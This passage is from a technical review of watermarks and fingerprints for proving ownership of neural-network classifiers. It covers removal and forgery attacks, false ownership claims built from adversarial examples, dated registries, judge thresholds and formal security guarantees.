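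Some marks were hard to remove without an attack designed for them. Uchida's mark withstood every method of altering the model except one that Lukas and colleagues devised against schemes of that type. The attackers also had considerable resources, including knowledge of the model's design. They had a third of the training data for attacks that altered the model and all the training images for attacks that trained a new one.

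Computing costs would not have stopped an attacker. Training an ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, which cost $43 to rent. The fastest way to train a substitute took 23 hours and cost about $10. Lukas and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume, as many watermark designers had, that an attacker has limited computing power.

### Restructuring the network

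*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that defeats white-box marks without any loss of accuracy. The attack adds dummy neurons, extra units whose effects cancel out or add nothing, so the model's weights are no longer where the verifier expects them. In Uchida's scheme, for example, the verifier multiplies a list of weights in a fixed order by a secret matrix, and the new units change that list. All nine white-box schemes tested failed to detect their marks after the attack.

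Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, in *DeepEclipse*, proposed another general framework for removing white-box marks in 2024.

This kind of restructuring doesn't change the model's answers, so it shouldn't affect a black-box check. A null-embedded model would give the original, patterned and inverted images the same labels as before, so the judge would calculate the same three accuracies. A judge with access to the weights should therefore also run a black-box check if the owner's mark allows it.

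*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reverse the restructuring. Its program, CANON, runs test inputs through the altered network to identify units whose outputs are always zero or always proportional to one another. It merges or deletes these units, then adjusts every later layer that used their output. CANON was tested on nine white-box schemes in four network designs, all trained on handwritten digits. Recovery usually took around ten seconds, and CANON made no structural changes to unattacked networks.

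The paper reports 100% recovery, but that result relies on a comparison with the model as it was before the attack. A certificate checks that the recovered weights match the original ones, allowing for changes in the order and scale of the units. When no certificate is available, the paper's fallback scores for eight of the nine schemes range from 33% to 61%, about the level expected by chance. The ninth, RIGA, returns to about 90% or more. For Uchida's scheme in one network, the score was 57% after the attack, 100% with the certificate and 58% without it.

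Recovery requires the original model, which an owner will often have. But if the suspect's weights match the original's once the dummy neurons are removed, the judge has direct evidence that the two models share a history and hardly needs the watermark. The judge would still need dates to establish who copied whom. The match could also disappear if the thief kept training the network after restructuring it, since training would change the weights. Jiang and colleagues' experiments include no further training between restructuring and recovery.

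### Substitutes trained on the model's answers

In model extraction, the attacker trains a new network on the original's answers instead of reusing its weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is very hard to prevent and that it produces a "watermark-free" substitute. They measured only the substitutes' normal accuracy and didn't run the ownership check on them. The substitutes are very likely watermark-free, though, because the attacker's images have no pixels set to 2000 or −2000, so the answers contain almost no information about how the original model responds to the pattern.

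They argue instead that extraction isn't worth the trouble. Their marked traffic-sign model had a normal accuracy of 96.1% after training on 39,000 images. A substitute trained on 100,000 unrelated ImageNet photographs reached 94.0%, compared with 78.7% for one trained on the same number of faces and 8.0% for one trained on random noise. In another test, the attacker started with 5,000 relevant images and generated further queries from them. Reaching 95% accuracy took about nine and a half times as long as training from scratch with labelled data.

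Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that traffic signs are a poor test of this argument. They trained one model from scratch on about 13% of the original data, or some 5,000 images, and it reached 95.0%. A model trained on the marked model's answers to the same images reached 95.4%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that imitation offers little advantage, but it also means that an attacker with 5,000 images could train a nearly equivalent model honestly. Theft is more tempting when labelled data are scarce, as with medical scans, and the original model's answers could be much more useful there.

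Lukas and colleagues found extraction to be the most effective kind of attack overall. It required suitable images, but the attacker didn't need to label them. For CIFAR-10, about 5,000 images were enough if the attacker started with a network already trained for another task, or 20,000 if the attacker started from scratch. ImageNet required at least 500,000. When the images came from a different source, almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet substitutes weren't accurate enough for the attack to count as a success. This partly supports Li and colleagues' point that data is hard to get.

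Two of the eleven schemes were designed to mark substitute models. DAWN gives wrong answers to a small share of a customer's queries, so that any model trained on the answers also learns a trigger set. The mark survived ordinary retraining on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and a version of the attack designed against DAWN succeeded on both.

The other scheme, entangled watermarks, makes the network process marked and ordinary images in similar ways internally, so a substitute that learns the ordinary task should also learn the mark. The mark did carry over on both datasets when the attacker trained a substitute of the same design from scratch. This was also the scheme against which attackers lost three points of accuracy on ImageNet. But the mark disappeared on both datasets when the substitute started from a network trained for another task. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark resides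 in the simple visual features of the early layers, which such a substitute already has and doesn't need to relearn.

Li and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were trying to entangle null embeddings in a similar way. Without something like that, a null-embedding check can detect a model whose weights were copied but will probably miss one trained on the original model's outputs.

### Why a failed check doesn't show independence

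A substitute with no mark would have high normal accuracy and low scores on both halves of the check, as an honest competitor's model would, so the judge can't tell the two apart from those numbers.

A failed check is weaker evidence against copying when more copies lose their marks. Suppose a judge initially thinks a suspect model is as likely to be a copy as not, and that independent models almost always fail the check. If half of all copies lose their marks, a failed check lowers the probability of copying from 50% to 33%. If nine in ten lose them, the probability falls only to 47%. No experiment can measure the real proportion, because thieves choose which attack to use and the successful ones don't report it.

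A passed check is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If half of all copies keep their marks and 0.3% of independent models pass by chance, a pass raises the probability of copying from 50% to 99.4%, assuming the claimant chose the mark honestly. But half of the copies would fail the check too, so an accused developer needs other evidence that a model is independent, such as dated training records and intermediate versions of the model.

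## Experiments with dishonest claimants, and what dated registration prevents

The 99.4% figure depends on the claimant having chosen the mark honestly. A dishonest claimant may make a false claim, one that passes verification against a model somebody else built independently. If the suspect model is already public, the claimant can fit a key to it, but a dated record can show that the key came after the model. If the suspect model doesn't exist yet, the claimant can register inputs that will probably fool any model for the task, and the early date then supports the false claim.

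### Fitting a key to a published model

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged keys for two older schemes without changing any of the model's weights. For Uchida and colleagues' scheme, they chose a new 256-bit message and adjusted the secret matrix until it extracted that message from the weights. This took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the model. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, they gave random labels to some images and added faint noise, which they adjusted until the model returned those labels. This took 100 seconds. Neither forgery required training data.

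Every forged bit and trigger matched, and so did the genuine ones. Further training didn't distinguish the forged marks from the genuine ones either. After Fan and colleagues retrained the trigger-set model for CIFAR-100, it reproduced 27.8% of the forged labels and 25.0% of the genuine ones.

They blamed the fact that a model's accuracy doesn't depend on which key someone presents, and proposed "passports" to create that dependence. Many networks multiply the output of each filter by a scale factor γ and add a shift β. Training normally sets these two numbers directly. In a passport layer, the network calculates them from its filters W and a secret input P, the passport:

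γ = average of (W ∗ P_γ), β = average of (W ∗ P_β).

The symbol ∗ means sliding the filters across the passport. The owner also trains the scale factors so that their plus and minus signs encode a signature. The model works normally with the right passport, but with counterfeits its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, showed that an attacker can make counterfeit passports that work. The attacker has the model's weights and about 10% of the training data, but not the original passport. Scale factors rarely change sign during ordinary training, which had protected the signature. To make sign changes easier, the attacker inserts a small two-layer network after the scale factors, then trains the scale factors and shifts on the available data.

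On a network with five passport layers, accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 88.2%, and 80% of the signs differed from the owner's. On a larger network with 18 passport layers, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.1%, and 47% of the signs differed, about as many as would differ in an unrelated signature. The attack was weaker on Caltech-256, a harder set of photographs, where accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.9% with ten passport layers.

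Passports and null embedding both tie a model's accuracy to its owner's key. Passports withstood the attacks their designers tried but later failed against one that outsiders built specifically for them. The evidence that null embedding resists piracy is the same kind that passports had before 2023, namely that it withstood attacks tried by its own designers.

### What an earlier date settles

A forger has to see the model before fitting a key to it. If the owner commits to a key in March and releases the model in April, a key forged from the released model can't have a date earlier than April. Liu and colleagues' procedure, described at the start, therefore rejects a claim when the other side has an earlier commitment. The same rule defeats marks that a thief trains into the model after its release, as well as counterfeit passports, which Chen and colleagues tested without considering dates.

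The commitment should cover more than the key. Riaño and colleagues hash the key together with the owner's identity, an identifier for the release and a hash of the marked model file. They submit the result to an outside timestamp service before publishing the model. A claimant then can't attach an old key to a different file or present somebody else's commitment as their own.

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a full public registry. DAWN plants a few wrong answers among its replies to each customer, fewer than 0.5% in the paper's examples. The owner posts a commitment to the model on a dated public bulletin board, then a commitment to each customer's set of wrong answers. A set counts only if the owner posted its commitment after the model's.

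When the owner accuses someone, the judge looks up both commitments and sends the triggers to the suspect model. The judge also checks that the owner's model doesn't give those wrong answers when DAWN is switched off. Without this check, a claimant could present ordinary mistakes that both models make as evidence.

The accused can contest the result by giving the judge their model file. The judge checks that the file produces the same outputs on the triggers as the online service, then looks up its registration date. If both sides have registered models, the model registered earlier counts as the original. A developer who never registered a model can't contest the result.

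Li and colleagues object that a thief might register first. The objection is sound, since a date doesn't show who made the file. A thief with early access wouldn't need to train a mark into the model, because they could forge a trigger set in a couple of minutes, as Fan and colleagues did, and register it with the stolen file. The owner's model would then match the thief's key, and the thief would have the earlier date.

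An owner can prevent this with little effort by posting a hash-based commitment before anyone outside the team gets the file. An employee who copies the model during training is harder to guard against. Intermediate versions of the model might show who trained it, and a scheme called proof-of-learning lets a judge repeat the training from them. But Liu and colleagues point out that this works only when the two models are identical, and that other researchers have faked such records with less work than training takes.

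They also knew of no model with a timestamp when they wrote. If a model has no timestamp, a claimant can still fit a key to it after its release, and the registry will have no record that disproves the claim.

### Where the judge puts the threshold

The judge also has to decide how many triggers a suspect model must match. The right number depends on the scheme, so Liu and colleagues have the judge rehearse it in advance by training a model and making an honest trigger set for it. The judge can then set the threshold in three ways:

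- **Independent:** the highest score among several models trained independently. Real copies will rarely escape, but an unlucky innocent model may exceed it.
- **Extracted:** the lowest score among several models derived from the judge's own. This protects innocent developers, but a thief only has to damage the mark slightly to get below it.
- **Mixed:** the average score of both groups. Liu and colleagues consider this the most sensible choice in practice.

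The experiments used derived models made by fine-tuning the original on its own answers. These models stay very close to the original, so the extracted threshold is usually high and hard for a false claimant to reach.

*DeepTracer* also sets its threshold, 20%, by comparing marked and clean models. Such thresholds reflect how clean models respond to an honest owner's triggers, but a dishonest claimant won't make triggers the same way.

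### Registering misleading inputs in advance

Liu and colleagues then showed how to make a false claim that predates the victim's model. The claimant knows nothing about the future model but has data similar to what its developer will use. The attack relies on adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that many fingerprints also use, because changes that fool one classifier often fool others trained for the same task.

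For a scheme like Adi and colleagues', the claimant proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier for the task, and several others to stand in for models that competitors might build. Liu and colleagues used ten stand-ins for CIFAR-10.
2. Take 100 ordinary images and shift each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error of all these classifiers. Repeat this 100 times, moving no pixel by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
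3. Record the wrong labels that result and present the images and labels as a trigger set.
4. Commit to the trigger set and the first classifier, get a timestamp, and wait for somebody to release a model for the same task.

The altered image x̂ is chosen to make this sum as large as possible:

ℓ(F(x̂), y) + (1/m) Σₖ ℓ(Fₖ(x̂), y).

Here F is the claimant's classifier, F₁ to F_m are the stand-ins, y is the correct label, and ℓ measures error. If the scheme requires a specific wrong label for each trigger, the claimant instead minimizes the error for that label.

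The claimant's own model matches the triggers because the claimant used it to help produce them. The commitment is genuine and dated early, so the claim depends only on whether an unrelated model makes the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues attacked six of the 16 schemes in their survey. Four were watermarks: Adi and colleagues' trigger set, entangled watermarks, DAWN, and Li and Zhang's scheme, which hides triggers in images that look normal. The other two were fingerprints. One uses "conferrable" adversarial examples, described at the start. The other, dataset inference, tests whether a suspect model learned from the claimant's training data.

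The table gives results in per cent for suspect models that differ from the claimant's in both design and training data. The last two columns are for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. The dataset inference numbers are a normalised measure of statistical difference rather than a share of triggers.

| Scheme | Independent threshold, CIFAR-10 | Mixed threshold, CIFAR-10 | Extracted threshold, CIFAR-10 | False-claim score, CIFAR-10 | Mixed threshold, faces | False-claim score, Rekognition |
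|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 | 68.4 |
| Entangled watermarks | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9 | 68.0 |
| Li and Zhang | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 | 55.5 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 | 14.1 | 99.9 |

Every false claim scored above the mixed threshold. When the two CIFAR-10 models shared either their design or their training data, scores for the five trigger-based schemes rose to between 78% and 100%. On ten ImageNet classes, scores for those schemes ranged from 73% to 97%, again above every mixed threshold.

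The extracted thresholds stopped some of the attacks. The paper's text names only Li and Zhang's scheme as an exception, but its table shows that DAWN's 76% threshold also stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 when the models differed in both respects. Li and Zhang's scheme resisted the attack on CIFAR-10 only because its threshold was 100%, which would also miss a real copy that had lost a single trigger.

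The attack takes little compute. Making the CIFAR-10 triggers took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, after roughly three hours of training the ten stand-ins. The claimant also doesn't need a highly accurate model. One with 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat the mixed thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%.

The Rekognition result shows that the attack can work on a commercial model whose design and training data the claimant doesn't know. It is less impressive for the trigger-based schemes, because the task has only two labels. Random labels would match about 50 of 100 triggers, which is above four of the five mixed thresholds, and would match 68 or more about once in 5,000 attempts. A judge who wanted random labels to pass no more than once in a million attempts would require 74 matches and would reject all five claims.

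### False claims without wrong labels

Dataset inference compares how far the claimant's training images and some public images lie from the suspect model's decision boundaries. A model usually classifies images it learned from more confidently, so a large difference suggests that it learned from the claimant's data. When Liu and colleagues ran the test honestly on Rekognition, the score was 0.0. They then altered the supposed training images so that most models would classify them very confidently, and the score rose to 99.9%.

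Dataset inference can also produce false accusations when the claimant is honest. On CIFAR-10, its threshold for independent models is higher than its threshold for extracted ones, so an honest competitor's model can score higher than an actual copy. Szyller, Zhang, Liu and Asokan showed in 2023 that the method gives false positives when two developers independently train on data from the same source.

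*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used similarly easy images against three fingerprints that compare how two models respond to test inputs. The attack made independent models look more like the claimant's. With ModelDiff on pictures of dogs, the average distance between the independent models and the claimant's fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. With Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114. Real copies averaged 0.095, so a strict threshold could still have separated the two groups.

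Designers of other schemes have since taken the threat into account. *SWAP* (2025) concerns soft prompts, which are learned numbers that adapt an image-and-text model to a new task. It considers a developer who registers a transferable mark in advance to claim prompts that other people develop independently.

### Whether the attack reaches null embedding

In their survey, Liu and colleagues group null embedding with Adi and colleagues' scheme. They say that false claims work the same way against the whole group, but they didn't attack null embedding, and their description of its pattern omits the signature that generates it. The reasoning below is based on the published definitions, and no experiment has tested it.

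The attack on Adi and colleagues' scheme works because the claimant can adjust the triggers pixel by pixel. With null embedding, the signature determines the whole mark, so the claimant can't adjust it to fool other models. Liu and colleagues' procedure also counts only wrong answers as matches, which suits true embedding, but null embedding requires correct answers. A false claimant needs an unseen model to pass both tests.

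The claimant can still choose the text to sign and, as described earlier, search for a signature whose mark happens to pass. Dates make this search harder because the claimant has to test marks on stand-ins for the suspect model and hope that one that passes there will also pass on a model nobody has trained yet. No random mark passed on Li and colleagues' unmarked models, so there may be very few such marks, or none.

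The choice of test images could matter more. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the judge assembles them. If the claimant supplied them instead, and the fixed label were "automobile", the claimant could submit only photographs of automobiles. A model unaffected by the block would then classify the original, patterned and inverted versions as "automobile". Both accuracies would be close to the model's normal accuracy, so the model would pass without containing a mark.

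The definition of true embedding rules this out by requiring the fixed label to differ from the correct one, but the formula the judge uses to calculate true-embedding accuracy doesn't include that requirement. The photographs don't all have to show automobiles, either. If a model is right 95% of the time and ignores the block, automobiles in about 85% of the photographs would be enough for it to pass the 80% threshold.

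This trick works only on a model that ignores the block, and such models should be rare when the block has its full-strength values of ±2000. The trick would be much easier if a service clipped those values, or if the judge scaled them down, as the Delft team may have done. A dishonest claimant therefore has a reason to argue for image processing that reduces them.

With a weakened block, the claimant could also look for pictures so close to the boundary between "frog" and "automobile" that the original pattern moves them to one side and the inverted pattern moves them to the other. But the pictures would also have to lie near that boundary in a network the claimant has never seen. That should be harder than Liu and colleagues' attack, which can push a picture well past the boundary. At full strength, small changes elsewhere in the picture should hardly matter, because a change of 16 brightness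 steps is about 0.06 on a scale where the block reaches 2000.

A judge can block both tricks by choosing ordinary test images at random, excluding those that truly belong to the fixed label's class when calculating true-embedding accuracy, and deciding how to process images before seeing the claim. Recovering a mark after transfer learning needs similar care because the procedure uses the claimant's training images. With these precautions, null embedding looks considerably harder to abuse than an ordinary trigger set.

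### Remedies for ordinary trigger sets

Triggers that fool most models for a task will also fool models that the judge trains, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several models and test every trigger set on them. If the check would declare all of these models stolen, the judge should reject the claim. This is probably the best remedy for small classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in 18 minutes, but few judges could afford to train several large commercial models.

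A claimant might submit many claims to learn how the judge's models behave, then make triggers that fool other models but not those. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The remedy also depends on the suspect model being dated. Otherwise, the claimant can tailor triggers to that model alone, and the judge's models will correctly fail to match them.

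The judge could also choose the triggers, and the owner would request a set before training and embed it, so a dishonest claimant couldn't tailor them. But every owner would have to involve the judge for every model, even though most models will never be disputed. Fingerprints avoid this problem because the judge can generate the test inputs once a dispute begins, provided the owner registered the model itself in time. Having the judge choose doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the claimant can doctor the training data beforehand.

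An idea from null embedding might give a similar result without a judge, though this too is untested. The owner of an ordinary trigger set could hash all 100 images together and take every label from the result. A claimant who altered one pixel to improve a match would then get a new random label for every image. With ten classes, the chance that an unrelated model matches at least 50 of the 100 labels is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ for each attempt, far too low for trial and error. Hashing the images one at a time wouldn't help, because the claimant could vary each image slightly until its hash gave the wanted label, which would take about ten attempts per image.

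Cryptographic proofs of correct computation are of limited use against dishonest claimants, who cheat while choosing the images. A claimant could validly prove that they followed every step of the watermarking procedure after that and still be making a false claim.

Developers could also try to protect themselves through adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. When Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way, the false-claim score fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, and normal accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. But 32.5% is still above the mixed threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' scheme, so the false claim would have succeeded. Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and a claimant can respond by altering the images more heavily. It seems unfair to ask an innocent developer to accept longer training and lower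 accuracy, especially for so little protection.

Shao and colleagues' defence for fingerprints instead restricts what counts as a match. The owner registers a fixed target, by default a logo of 256 black and white cells, and alters test images until the model's outputs reproduce it. A suspect model matches if its outputs get no more than 31.6% of the cells wrong. A random response would match less than once in a billion times, but as with other keys, that calculation doesn't cover images chosen to fool many models.

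Shao and colleagues tested that case by including unrelated models when they optimised the images. The error rates on independent models hardly changed. They say this is because it's much harder to make unrelated models produce one particular pattern than to make them agree on any answer. Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks are a reason for caution because they still scored 69% on CIFAR-10, although they had to control only one label per image.

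The defence also produced no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models, whereas five earlier black-box fingerprints had false-alarm rates of 4% to 40%. Those comparisons reused 48 models derived from four originals, two that classified dogs and two that classified flowers. Many of the "independent" models therefore came from an original trained for a different task. A competitor's model for the same task would be a harder test.

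## What has been proved mathematically about watermark verification

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of and that experiments therefore can't test. The existing proofs mostly concern whether the key matches the suspect model and whether the match could have occurred by chance, and none addresses who legally owns the model.

### Four definitions of security

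Adi and colleagues gave their trigger-set scheme a formal definition of security. The owner has two keys. The marking key contains the trigger images, their labels and the random strings behind the commitments. The verification key contains only the commitments, so the owner can publish it. A secure scheme has four properties:

- Functionality preservation: the marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one.
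- Non-trivial ownership: an attacker who fixes a key before seeing a model can't pass verification on that model.
- Unremovability: an attacker who has the marked model and the verification key can't produce a model that is about as accurate but fails verification.
- Unforgeability: an attacker who has the verification key, but not the marking key, can't produce a marking key that passes with it.

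"Can't" means that an attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of success, and that this chance shrinks extremely fast as the owner raises the security setting.

Unforgeability stops a rival from opening the owner's commitments and posing as the owner. Neither unforgeability nor non-trivial ownership covers a thief who makes a new pair of keys after seeing the model. Adi and colleagues address this case outside the definitions, by having the owner timestamp the commitments.

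They also leave piracy out of the theory. A judge could tell a thief's later mark from the owner's if the thief's were easy to remove, but unremovability requires marks to be hard to remove. They test piracy by experiment instead, and Li and colleagues later got the opposite result.

### Building a watermark from a backdoor

The owner draws a random trigger set, commits separately to each image and each label, and trains the backdoor into the model. The judge then checks that every trigger label is wrong, that the commitments open correctly, and that the model returns the chosen labels for all but a small share ε of the triggers.

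Adi and colleagues prove that this construction is secure if the commitment scheme is secure and the backdoor is "strong". They show that anyone who could break the watermark could also break either the commitment scheme or the strong backdoor. For example, the commitments reveal essentially nothing about the triggers, so a forger who managed to open them would almost certainly open them to different images, which the commitment scheme's binding property rules out.

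The cryptographic ingredient is standard, but the strong backdoor is an assumption about neural networks. Its most important part is persistency, which requires that any method an attacker can use to remove the backdoor within a certain time can also turn any other model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in the same time. Removing the mark would then be no quicker than training a new model. Adi and colleagues assume persistency without proving that any real backdoor has it, and unremovability follows fairly directly from that assumption.

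Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. Lukas and colleagues' fastest ImageNet substitute, for example, took less than a quarter of the time needed to train from scratch. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave attackers only 20% of the training data. After the attackers fine-tuned marked CIFAR-10 models, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked models detected Adi and colleagues' mark in only 20% of the resulting models. Distillation worked equally well. Both attacks benefit from having a good model to start from or imitate, an advantage that persistency rules out. The theorem is still correct, but it probably doesn't apply to these backdoors.

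The proof of non-trivial ownership has a different weakness. It covers two kinds of trigger that an attacker might register in advance. For images with no correct label, such as abstract pictures, it assumes that a model picks labels at random. For ordinary images, it relies on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 93% of the time should give the attacker's wrong labels for at most 7% of these images.

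Accuracy is an average over randomly chosen images, so it doesn't show how a model will perform on images an attacker has chosen deliberately. A model can be right on 93% of ordinary photographs and wrong on nearly every photograph altered to mislead it. The false ownership claims that Liu and colleagues demonstrated rely on this difference.

The calculation is still useful for an honest owner who picks triggers and labels at random. Adi and colleagues give a formula for the number of triggers needed, but as printed it produces a negative number. The standard form of Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite, gives 65 triggers for ten classes and a 7% error allowance. With that many triggers, the probability of a match by chance is below 2⁻¹²⁸ if the model's predictions are independent.

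An owner can also limit how freely the triggers can be chosen. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, the owner generates all the trigger inputs and labels from one secret key and commits to that key before deployment. A judge can then regenerate the triggers from the key and reject a set that a claimant has adjusted image by image.

### A guarantee for small changes to the weights

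*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) proved a narrower result that doesn't depend on how an attacker trains. It guarantees a minimum trigger accuracy for every model whose weights are within a stated Euclidean distance of the original's.

The judge doesn't measure trigger accuracy on the model itself. Instead, the judge makes many copies, adds random noise from a bell curve to every weight, measures each copy's trigger accuracy and takes the median. If an attacker moves the weights by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too, but it still overlaps with the original cloud. This gives the guarantee:

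median after the attack ≥ the Φ(−r/σ) percentile before it.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With σ = 1 and r = 1, Φ(−1) is about 16%. So if 84% of the original's noisy copies score at least 51% on the triggers, no change of length 1 or less can bring the median below 51%.

The owner also adds noise during training to make the noisy copies score well, and this roughly doubles the computing time. Bansal and colleagues estimated the percentiles from 10,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence but not certainty. The table gives the guaranteed trigger accuracy in per cent for triggers with a word stamped on them.

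| Task and noise level | Normal accuracy | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.6 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1.0 | Distance 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, σ = 1 | 99.4 | 95 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 | 84.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 74 |

An unmarked CIFAR-10 model reached 89.3%, so the stronger guarantee cost about five points of normal accuracy.

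These distances are small. The network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, so a distance of 1 spread evenly would change each weight by 0.0003. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 model at a low learning rate moved it by 2.85 in the first epoch, and a rate ten times higher moved it by about 20. Normal fine-tuning by a thief will therefore move the model outside the guaranteed region before finishing one pass through the data.

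Bansal and colleagues argue that a guarantee beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, because the most damaging change of that size cut the model's accuracy to 8.4%. But changes in other directions, such as those made by fine-tuning, can be much larger and leave the model working well, so a guarantee that covered them would still be useful to an owner.

A model retrained from scratch, or made by model extraction, starts from different random weights, so its final weights need not be close to the original's. The distance between the two models isn't defined if the new one has a different design, or if it is a copy that a thief has restructured with dummy neurons. The mark may survive outside the region the proof covers, but only experiments can show whether it does. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the smoothed mark stayed at 100% through 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but distillation combined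 with regularisation, a constraint on the weights, removed it completely.

The guarantee also covers only whether the key will still match. Bansal and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that unrelated models fail the trigger test. A judge can confirm that a suspect model lies within the guaranteed distance only by comparing its weights with the owner's, and weights that close would be evidence of copying even without a mark.

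*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee aimed at model extraction, though its method doesn't train a mark into the model. The owner adds noise to the model's internal representation of each input. A judge later estimates how much information this noisy representation shares with the suspect model's, and compares the estimate with a threshold. Shen and colleagues prove that the risk of a wrong verdict from estimation error shrinks exponentially as the judge uses more test inputs.

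However, their bound on missed copies is useful only if a copy's true score lies above the threshold, which they don't prove. They say only that independent models "typically" score low. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the scores separated copies from independent models perfectly for four network designs, which is encouraging but only experimental evidence for the most important assumption. The judge also needs the suspect model's internal representations, which an ordinary online service doesn't return.

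### How much ownership information fits in a label

Hu and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction, by proving a limit on what a watermark can do. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. For a classifier with C classes, they prove that

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y_sem) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y_sem).

Ŷ is the label the model returns, Y_w is the label the watermark calls for, and Y_sem is the correct label. The left side is the information about the watermark that the model's answer carries beyond what the correct label reveals. The right side is how much more information the answer can carry after conveying the correct label.

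With ten equally common classes, a label can carry at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. A classifier that is right 94% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, uses about 2.8 bits for the ordinary task, which leaves about half a bit per answer for the watermark. A perfect classifier would use all 3.3 bits for the task and leave none for the watermark.

An owner can avoid this limit by using abstract images, which have no correct label to conflict with the chosen one. But Hu and colleagues also prove that if the triggers never overlap with ordinary inputs, there is an internal representation that is ideal for the ordinary task and carries no information about the mark. An unmarked model could then perform the ordinary task just as well, although the proof doesn't give a thief a way to find such a model.

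One paper concludes that marks tied to ordinary images reduce accuracy, while marks on unrelated images are easy to remove. A test of the first claim used 250 rotated photographs from a single CIFAR-10 class as triggers. Giving them all the same wrong label cut normal accuracy from 93.8% to 82.5%. Giving each a random label cut it only to 91.6%, but fine-tuning then reduced the share of triggers that produced their assigned labels from 92% to 16%.

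The larger drop in accuracy doesn't really test the inequality. A watermark label that never varies carries no information in this technical sense, so the inequality places no limit on it. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the model may have learned to mislabel most of one class, which makes up a tenth of the test images. An owner needs only a few hundred triggers, and mistakes on those needn't affect other images. The limit on a label's capacity is proved, but the claim that no label-only mark can be both durable and harmless rests on experiments.

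Hu and colleagues' own scheme, TOPMark, uses the probabilities that many services return with their top few labels. It ignores the main prediction and uses a secret hash to divide the other classes into two groups. Each trigger input gives one bit, a 0 or a 1, depending on which group has the higher average probability. The predicted label can stay correct, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most 0.3 points.

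TOPMark detected an average of 99.5% of marked models across the removal attacks in its main comparison, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each setting had only 20 unmarked models, so that rate corresponds to one false alarm, and a court would want a much larger test. A thief can also block this check by returning labels without probabilities.

### Putting the mark in a model's explanations

Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Explanation as a Watermark*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, also keep the predicted label correct. They put the mark in the pattern of which parts of an image matter to the model. The judge extracts it in four steps:

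1. Divide a trigger image into k parts, and make many copies with random parts blacked out.
2. Record the probability that the model gives the correct label for each copy.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which parts are visible. Each part gets a weight, positive if showing it tends to raise the probability and negative if it tends to lower it.
4. Read each weight's sign as one bit.

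The owner trains the model until the signs encode a chosen message, such as a logo. Shao and colleagues embedded 1,024 bits in a CIFAR-10 model, and at least 98.9% of them matched. Normal accuracy was 90.5% without the watermark and between 89.0% and 90.5% with it, depending on the kind of trigger. On 100 ImageNet classes, the largest drop in accuracy was about 3.5 points. The method also works on language models, and *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) applies the idea to networks that process graphs.

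Shao and colleagues state that a forger succeeds against a k-bit message with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is essentially zero for 1,024 bits. Their proof assumes the forger picks a trigger at random and has an even chance of getting each bit right. A forger could instead adjust the trigger image to produce the wanted bits, or extract a message first and then claim to have chosen it.

The proof also concerns a match on all k bits, whereas the judge accepts any match that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For a 1,024-bit message with equal numbers of black and white cells, matching about 54% of the bits would be enough. An unrelated model should therefore pass about once in 100 tries, or once in 200 if the judge counts only matches above 50%. Genuine marks score so highly that the judge could require a much closer match and still accept almost all of them.

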